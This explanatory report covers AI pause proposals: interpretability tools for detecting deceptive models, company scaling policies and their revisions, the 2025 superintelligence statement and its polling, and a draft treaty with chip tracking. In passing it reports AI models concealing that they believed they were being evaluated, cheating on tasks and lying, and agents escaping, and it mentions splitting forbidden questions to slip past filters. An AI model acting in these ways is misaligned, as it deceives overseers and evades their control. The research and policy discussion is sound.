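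*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The method trains two copies of a model together. One turns the numbers that represent the model's internal state into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain information about the state. The researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind for some of its monitoring, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

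Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, the answer to the institute's second question is better than most of the field believes. But Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis. Even someone who knows what each neuron responds to may be unable to predict what the whole model will do.

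Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have come closest to passing the test for deceptive models. AI agents using their translation method did better than the alternatives at investigating a misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing the data that had made it misbehave. But researchers had deliberately misaligned that model. A developer who wants to show that its own model is trustworthy has to find a flaw that nobody planted, or show convincingly that there isn't one.

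## Company promises to stop, 2023 to 2026

The institute's question about what would make a company pause drew the most detailed answers of the seven it asked. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies.

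### Threshold, test, safeguard, stop

These policies are built on if-then commitments. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a set step, such as stopping, if a model shows a set capability or risk. It usually has four parts:

1. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. This is the capability threshold.
2. It tests its models for that ability at set intervals.
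3. It lists the safeguards that a model with that ability needs.
4. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company stops until they are.

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models at the time were at ASL-2, which meant they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. A model's trained refusals didn't count in its favour, because someone who stole the model could cheaply remove them.

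Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. The tests were meant to give a warning when a model had one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If a model fell just short of that warning level at one test, it would have up to four times as much effective compute by the next, or about two-thirds of the dangerous amount, so training could continue briefly while staff finished testing.

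Some ASL-3 safeguards had to be ready before training continued. These were mostly meant to protect the model's weights, so that criminals would be unlikely to steal them and states would find it expensive to do so. Other safeguards had to be ready before anyone used the model, even inside the company. Experts would spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get seriously harmful help from the model, and they had to fail.

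If a test indicated that a model might be close to the next level and the required security wasn't in place, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test turned out to be too cautious, Anthropic could resume training after writing a better one. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down the weights and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

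The policy had two large gaps. Anthropic hadn't yet defined ASL-4, though it promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model. It also reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to cause a catastrophe. Even so, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

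OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The company would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, then rate it again with safeguards in place. It would release a model only if the second rating was medium or lower, but would keep developing it if that rating was high. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, made the loosest promise of the three because it gave the company an alternative to stopping. If a model neared a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready, the company would either put development or deployment on hold or take other steps, such as designing more precise tests.

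Google DeepMind and OpenAI later tied their promises to what competitors did. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that following its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledged doing so.

### One failed test stops every developer

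In late 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme they called coordinated pausing. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause and notify its competitors, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once they had studied the danger and put adequate precautions in place.

In Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023), Schuett contrasted this with the six-month letter. Under this approach, nobody would have to pause without evidence of danger, the length of a pause would depend on the problem, and there might be many pauses. He thought the biggest obstacle was a lack of reliable tests, and only a few dozen people could run such tests at the time.

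Competition law was another obstacle. Companies that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel, even if their motive is safety, and Schuett thought a contract between laboratories to pause was "probably just illegal". He suggested that each developer could instead sign a contract with the same outside auditor, who would run the tests and require the pauses, so that no developer would have a contract with a rival. But the scheme works only if the leading developers all choose that auditor, and a competition authority might well ask whether they had agreed to do so. A law requiring the pauses would avoid the problem, and Schuett did want government enforcement eventually.

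A developer that stops alone after admitting to a failed test loses ground to its rivals, so it has a strong reason to find that its model passed. The scheme weakens that incentive because everyone stops and the developer keeps its place. But its rivals then have a reason to dispute the result, which is another argument for an outside auditor.

### The promise in Seoul

AI companies never adopted coordinated pausing, but at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

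The promise covers development as well as release, so its wording is as strong as that of Anthropic's first policy. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had exceeded them, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise. A company could also set its threshold by how much risk it adds to what rivals already cause, so almost any model would pass if the rivals were dangerous enough.

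### A safety case and how to reject one

To keep the Seoul promise, a company has to decide whether a model's risk is below the threshold, and a few test scores can't settle that. A safety case sets out the full argument so that a reviewer can look for the weak point. As an invented example, suppose a company wants to release a model that knows enough biology to help a novice make a weapon. Its safety case might look like this:

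- **Claim:** releasing the model through the company's app won't make it significantly more likely that a small group of novices causes mass deaths.
- **Argument:** novices would need the model's help with several difficult steps, a filter blocks that help, and nobody can use the model without the filter.
- **Evidence:** experts made 300 separate attempts to get past the filter and all of them failed. A security firm tried to steal the weights and failed as well.

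The trial's 300 failures in a row don't comfortably rule out a success rate of 1% per attempt, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of that result (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An attacker who tries 100 times at a 1% success rate has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The company would need to test many more attempts, or show evidence that it catches attackers after the first few.

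The argument could also fail if employees use the model without the filter, or if an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. The reviewer might accept all of this and still find the claim too narrow, because it leaves out trained biologists and hostile governments.

Anthropic moved towards this approach in October 2024. It replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This let staff use the best tests available but left more to their judgement.

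### The first policy in practice

In its review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted several lapses. One round of tests was three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area staff hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer, saying that rushed tests were worse and that nobody could yet predict the buffer reliably. Both reasons are plausible, but the changes also made the rules easier to keep.

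In February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff feared that the model could help people make biological weapons. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that they offered to check it in 72 hours without sleep, but Dario Amodei told them to take longer. At the time, Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. After almost a week, the team decided that the model was below ASL-3, and the company released it slightly late, a delay Amodei called "painful".

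In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its newest models was low, so it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that check both users' questions and the model's answers. The safeguards were ready, so the policy didn't require a pause. This is probably the best evidence that if-then commitments can work, because the prospect of having to stop had pushed the company to build the filters in time.

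But Anthropic had also made the security standard easier to meet that month. On 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. Before that, it had excluded only those who were highly sophisticated and worked for a state. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters.

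### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, omitted the quoted words.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also stopped promising strong protection against theft by states on its own, and instead recommended it for the whole industry. The company dropped the threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and kept only a much higher one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Two weeks earlier, it had found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but admitted that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. The existing safeguards stayed in place.

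Anthropic replaced the promise to stop with more disclosure. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, which estimates how dangerous its models are and explains why it is going ahead despite the risks. A report needs outside review only if it covers a model above the AI research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, asks for a review.

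Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. The table compares the 2023 policy with the July 2026 version in three situations.

| Situation when safeguards are missing | 2023 policy | July 2026 policy |
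|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until they are ready | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the lead is gone |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause until they are ready | Delay until Anthropic matches the rivals |
| The race is close and one rival is careless | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | No promise to delay |

The last situation is the one most people worry about, and a single careless rival can cause it. In that case Anthropic has to explain its decision in a Risk Report. If the report relies heavily on the danger from rivals, the board and the trust must approve it. The company added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best, but it did not commit to doing so.

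### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, it had expected a model to cross a threshold visibly, which would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, and it couldn't show that the risk was either low or high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished there were stronger models. Second, the US government had turned towards competition and growth. Third, some of the safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for one company. The research institute RAND had concluded that protecting weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

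Anthropic had promised to stop, but it argued that if it did, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is the old objection that careless developers would continue while careful ones paused.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, had pushed for it for about a year. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, because finding them could force a pause and badly damage the company. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also thought no frontier company would ever slow down much on its own because of such a policy, and that some were close enough behind the leaders to treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

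Karnofsky's account of the pressure is believable, and publishing it was against the company's interest. But it supports outside judgment at least as well as it supports removing the commitment to stop. If a company can't be trusted to judge whether it must stop, someone else could judge, as in the auditor version of coordinated pausing. Removing the commitment makes the company's assessment more honest, but the assessment then has less effect on what the company does.

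Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, because Anthropic had already widened its emergency clause in 2024 to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would break. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new Risk Reports. They also pointed out that a real pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a Risk Report in which a company admits high risk and defends going ahead will not get the same reaction.

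### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* that it had joined a coalition accusing the company of a "reckless attempt" to build self-improving AI and consolidate power. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the coalition signed, accuses Anthropic of warning that such AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suited it.

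The signatories disagree about almost everything else. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, noted that they include Nobel and Turing prize winners as well as Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster AI development. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also signed, as did Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. The list is therefore evidence of wide distrust of Anthropic, but only weak evidence of support for a pause.

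Anthropic answers the charge of racing with the argument it made in February, that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported that in June the company had again said a real pause needs several companies in several countries to stop together under rules everyone can check. The word "quietly" is also unfair to the February rewrite, which the company announced and explained at length, though the word better describes some of the smaller changes in the changelog.

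The charge about reputation is harder to answer, because Karnofsky wrote that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was committed to pausing on its own, and that the company was responsible for that impression. Customers and recruits who chose Anthropic for that reason relied on a promise that its policy lead thought it should never have made.

### How outsiders grade the plans

Anthropic still came first in the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. It scored 2.66, a C+, on a scale where an A is worth 4, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. xAI scored 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33, all Fs. The reviewers graded companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. No company got an A in any area.

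Anthropic led in every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI scored 2.54. Anthropic therefore had the highest score for safety frameworks five months after dropping its promise to pause. The ranking is relative, so a company's framework can come first without committing the company to stop. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

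The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their earlier voluntary bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, but both received failing grades. This suggests that signing required very little, though a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke its word.

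### Has any company stopped training because of its own threshold?

There is no public case of a company stopping because a model reached a level at which the company had promised to stop. Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by days, then found it below the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic had the required safeguards ready. OpenAI came closest when it paused parts of its frontier development in 2026, but it did so because its agents had escaped, not because a model had reached such a level. The US government, not a company policy, forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models that June.

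The latest halt also concerns releases. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is a much bigger step than the 2025 delay, though it is not a pause in training. Anthropic took it after giving up its promise to pause, which counts against the view that only binding commitments change behaviour.

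No company is known to have paused a training run under these promises, though one might have done so without telling anyone. The promises may still have worked, since a good if-then commitment gets safeguards built before a stop is necessary. The real test would have come if models had reached a capability level for which safeguards couldn't be ready in time. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach such a level within two years, and the company rewrote its policy before that happened.

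## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

On 22 October 2025, four months before Anthropic dropped its promise to stop, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which would not depend on companies' promises. The prohibition would stay in force until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

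The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months on every new model stronger than GPT-4, while the 2025 statement covers only superintelligence and has no end date. Both put the burden of proof on developers, but only the statement would keep the halt in place if nobody produces evidence of safety or if scientists can't agree about it.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz explained why he signed. He took the statement to mean that, under present conditions, nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly leading to superintelligence. He noted that most of the loudest critics didn't expect superintelligence within a few years, so by their own forecasts the ban would burden companies very little until then. He now thought he had been wrong to welcome the 2023 letter, because opponents had spent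 years using it to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI.

His point about cost is fair, but it depends on someone being able to tell in advance which training run would produce superintelligence. The definitions leave this unclear. The statement's introduction describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the Future of Life Institute's press release says "most". An AI that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and law but couldn't run a company might be banned under the press release's definition but not under the introduction's.

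### Who signed it

The first signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates and Steve Wozniak. They also included people from both sides of US politics, such as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed too, as did Prince Harry and a papal adviser on AI. Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatures soon after the launch. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter had.

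Max Tegmark, the institute's president, described their differing reasons in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate recorded in November 2025. Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Bannon feared that workers made obsolete by AI would depend on handouts, and religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity. Proof that superintelligence was controllable would address Mullen's concern but do little to address the others, so the coalition probably needed the condition about public support as much as the one about safety.

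Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers say has a significant chance of causing human extinction. That description reasonably fits the first condition, which works much like drug approval, but not the second, since the public could refuse a system that every scientist considered safe. The statement itself calls for a "prohibition" until both conditions hold.

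### Can anyone show that it is safe without building it?

The best-known objection came from Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes his original post, and he filled in the argument when he debated Tegmark. It goes roughly like this:

1. The ban ends only when scientists agree that superintelligence is safe.
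2. To find that out, somebody has to build at least large parts of it and test them in a restricted setting.
3. The ban stops everyone from doing so.
4. Either the ban never ends, then, or governments exempt a specially approved institution.
5. That institution would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology ever made, under governments that already have "militaries, police, and a monopoly on legitimate violence".

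Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization that runs a podcast, that there was at least an 80% chance of something he would call superintelligence within 20 years. But he put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%, whereas Tegmark put the chance of people losing control without regulation at more than 90%. If Ball's estimate is about right, almost any government monopoly is more dangerous than the AI takeover it is supposed to prevent.

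Ball objected specifically to the exit condition. He wrote that he would have kept quiet if the statement had said never to build superintelligence. That surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI and who assumed that "until" was a concession to people like Ball. Ball's position is consistent, though, because a permanent ban doesn't require anyone to run safety tests.

The second step is the one to attack, and there are three ways of doing it.

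The statement allows researchers to study weaker systems, which is a good way to find out that people aren't ready to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick current models into producing forbidden output, and that the models cheat on tasks and lie despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. If developers can't solve these easier problems, they probably can't control something much smarter. Good results on weaker systems would be much less informative about whether people are ready, because Scher and colleagues expect far harder alignment problems to appear only in more capable systems, where people might not recover from a failure.

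In principle, theory could be used to assess the safety of superintelligence before anyone builds it. Tegmark and three students at MIT tried to calculate the risk of failure in advance, as reactor designers do, for a popular proposal in which people supervise strong AI with help from a chain of weaker AIs. By Tegmark's account, control failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Such a result can count against a method, but a favourable one would be harder to trust because it would hold only if the real system matched the assumptions. AAAI (2025), a report by the main scientific society for AI, lists as an open question whether anyone can formally verify that a system meets safety requirements, or whether this is "hopeless in the age of neural networks".

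Developers could also work in stages, building a slightly stronger system under tight restrictions, predicting how it will behave, and continuing only if independent experts accept the results. This is close to the drug-approval model that Tegmark favours, and of the three approaches it probably comes closest to showing safety. But Ball is partly right about this approach, since somebody would be building towards superintelligence during the ban. The last stage would still be a jump from a system that people could shut down to one that they perhaps couldn't.

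Staged testing does weaken Ball's conclusion. Many drug companies run trials under licence, and no single institution makes all the drugs. Simeon, a critic in the online argument over Ball's post, made the related point that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. But Tegmark also compared superintelligence to hydrogen bombs and plutonium research, which governments keep almost entirely to themselves. If the final stages are that dangerous, it is hard to imagine several private companies running them, and something like Ball's monopoly would result.

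The statement requires consensus rather than proof, so scientists could accept some risk, as Mowshowitz would. That would make the ban easier to end, which would weaken Ball's objection.

### From a ban to a licence

Ball also objected that nobody could define superintelligence in a statute without banning useful things. He imagined a future GPT-7 that has solved most open problems in mathematics and is better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He didn't think such a system was inherently dangerous, but many definitions of superintelligence would cover it.

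Tegmark replied that the vagueness was deliberate. People agreed that child labour was wrong before anyone had settled the legal meaning of "child" or "labour", and experts worked out the details afterwards. He also said that a law needn't define superintelligence. It could instead list outcomes that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government, and require companies to convince independent experts that their systems wouldn't cause any of these outcomes.

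Ball observed that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark didn't disagree. Scher and colleagues started from the same statement but proposed a treaty that prohibits large training runs regardless of what a company can show about safety. Over 130,000 people have therefore signed a statement that its supporters can interpret as two very different policies.

Ball raised a new objection to the licensing version. He argued that because AI affects so many jobs and industries, the regulator's task would expand until groups threatened by AI used it to block a harmless model that might put people out of work. He wouldn't support having the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he said the results wouldn't worry him. Limiting the regulator to a narrow question like that one would therefore address much of his objection, if legislators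 can keep it narrow.

### Who would declare a scientific consensus?

The statement doesn't say how many scientists have to agree, which scientists count, or who announces the result. A survey could measure agreement, but someone has to choose the sample and the question. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on how the question was asked, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, so they were far from a consensus on safety.

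An official panel could weigh the evidence instead of counting opinions. Tegmark wants experts with no money at stake. AAAI notes that this is difficult because universities can't afford to develop the leading models, and partnerships with industry may create conflicts of interest. The people who know the systems best usually work for the companies that sell them. A panel of outsiders would need guaranteed access to the models and a rule for handling disagreement. The ban could last forever if one dissenting expert in ten can block approval, but a bare majority would hardly be a "broad" consensus.

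A treaty would again change who makes the decision. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an executive council, with the United States and China as its first members. These two rival governments would decide, though scientists could advise the council.

### What the 64% figure measured

The institute published a poll alongside the statement, and many news reports said that 64% of Americans agreed with the statement. The figure is real, but it came from two different questions.

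*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is the pollster Bryson Gillette's report on its online survey of 2,000 US adults. The survey ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and had a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They rated reasons for and against developing it, and later gave their own position.

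On that question, 64% were "not bought in". This group combines the 30% who thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with those (by subtraction, about 34%) who would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Another 16% were ambiguous, and 16% were happy for companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. SiliconANGLE (2025) correctly reported the 64% as support for either suspending development until the technology is proven safe or banning it outright.

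A separate question asked whether people supported or opposed several approaches to advanced AI, including an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports 64% support for this as well. Reports that describe the 64% as support for an immediate pause are therefore also right if they refer to this question.

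The pause result is the less reliable of the two. Respondents could support as many approaches as they liked, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least 37% must have supported both that and an immediate pause, which are incompatible. They may have been approving of anything that sounded cautious.

The institute's press release also stretched the first result by describing the 64% as people who want no superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe, when nearly half of them had said never. Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" is weaker still. It counts everyone as opposed except the 5% who chose development as quickly as possible, so the 95% includes the roughly 11% who were content with normal business development.

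People who knew more about what current AI can do were more cautious. Of those who scored highest on a test of this knowledge, 72% were not in favor of superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. This makes it harder to dismiss the result as a product of ignorance. But 39% of daily users and 52% of people who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development.

### How the alternative changes the answer

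The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows that support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters through online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, and made them choose between pairs of policies. The ban in these questions would prohibit AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

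| Choice offered | Ban | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI safety rules | 38% | 47% |

Support for the ban on stronger AI falls by 42 points when the alternative is safety standards rather than no rules. The pollsters concluded that voters were mostly rejecting the lack of rules. That seems right, and it suggests that far fewer than the 64% who backed an immediate pause in 2025 would have chosen one over strict regulation.

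But in the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and only 8% disagreed. That position is much closer to what the statement asks for. The ban that lost to safety standards would stop anything stronger than the models of June 2026, which makes it more like the 2023 letter. The two results are consistent if voters want ordinary AI regulated and superhuman AI held back. Still, people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding sentence when nobody mentions the downsides, so support for an actual law is probably lower than 82%.

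Wording had a smaller effect on earlier polls. In 2023, 51% to 61% of Americans supported a pause on AI research, and the lowest figure came from a more neutrally worded question.

All of this is reasonable evidence that the second condition was unmet in the United States in 2025 and 2026. It doesn't show when the condition would be met, because the statement sets no threshold and doesn't specify whose public has to agree. These polls covered only Americans, while a superintelligence would affect everyone. Because a question's wording can shift the result by 40 points, whoever wrote the deciding question could largely choose the answer. A vote in a legislature would be harder to manipulate that way, but it would measure public support less directly.

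### AI researchers are less keen on a halt

In AAAI's survey for its 2025 report, 70% of researchers opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, so it covered more than superintelligence. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* gives the sample as 475 people, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, so fewer people may have answered this question.

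Although 70% of respondents opposed a halt, 82% in the same survey wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop, and 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, apparently describing the same results, adds that the majority either didn't support a halt or thought that nobody could enforce one, so the 70% may include people who consider a halt desirable but hopeless. People who think a danger is remote also have little reason to stop for it, and 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

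No survey here asked both researchers and the public the statement's exact question, but *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closest. It surveyed about 250 AI researchers and 360 members of the public on how governments should treat AI that has experiences of its own, using a scale on which scores above zero meant agreement. The public leaned slightly towards governments discouraging such AI (an average of 0.30), while researchers leaned against it (−0.53) and rejected a ban more firmly (−0.91). Researchers did want developers to put safeguards in place now (0.79). Conscious AI is a different subject, but if the gap is similar for superintelligence, scientists could declare it safe years before the public accepts it, and the statement would keep the ban in place until both had agreed.

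## Designs for an international halt and ways to check it

The Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition but did not specify how governments would enforce it. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a full draft treaty for enforcing one. They describe its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

### What the draft agreement would stop

The United States and China would lead the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft's goal is therefore worldwide membership. Countries that joined would get access to AI infrastructure, and those that refused might face sanctions.

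The US-Chinese Executive Council would decide by consensus. Under it, a technical body would run the monitoring, and either country could veto its decisions.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, though the technical body may exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
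| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The limit on older models exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't recall those copies, but they can try to stop people from making them much more capable.

The treaty text defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but inspectors would never have to recognise such a system, because unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build one. This largely avoids Dean Ball's objection that nobody can define superintelligence in a law. The treaty would also ban many harmless models, which its drafters accept because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

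### Finding the chips

Inspectors can't enforce a training limit unless they know where the chips are. The draft would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips to be kept at a declared site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

Each government would have 120 days to register these groups of chips, listing their location, type and number, and serial numbers where possible. It would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that a country couldn't report chips as scrap and repair them in secret.

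New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. Most can be traced through sales records, but Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

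A missile silo stays in one place and has one purpose. Chips fit in a lorry, and a rack of them looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A training run can therefore be easier to hide than a silo, but that depends heavily on its size:

| H100s at a secret site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Planned deadline for finding it | What could reveal it to a rival country |
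|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, electricity use, sales records, informants |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, smuggling investigations, informants, sometimes satellite images |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, smuggling investigations, informants |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | The same, though inspections are less reliable |

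One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so the largest sites need the electricity supply of a small city. Satellite images show the transmission lines and the waste heat. A government could hide a data centre inside an aluminium smelter, which also uses a lot of power, so inspectors would visit smelters too.

Most of the deadlines fall just before a site of that size could finish a forbidden run. The 100,000-chip site could finish one before its deadline, but it is also the hardest to hide. The 10²⁴ limit also leaves some margin, because matching the largest runs of 2025, at about 10²⁶ FLOP, would take 10,000 H100s nearly four months or 100 H100s about 32 years.

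Someone evading a halt could try to split a large training run across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that advances in this kind of distributed training could make such a run possible with perhaps 5,000 chips at each site. They would therefore concentrate on tracking chips rather than looking for secret data centres.

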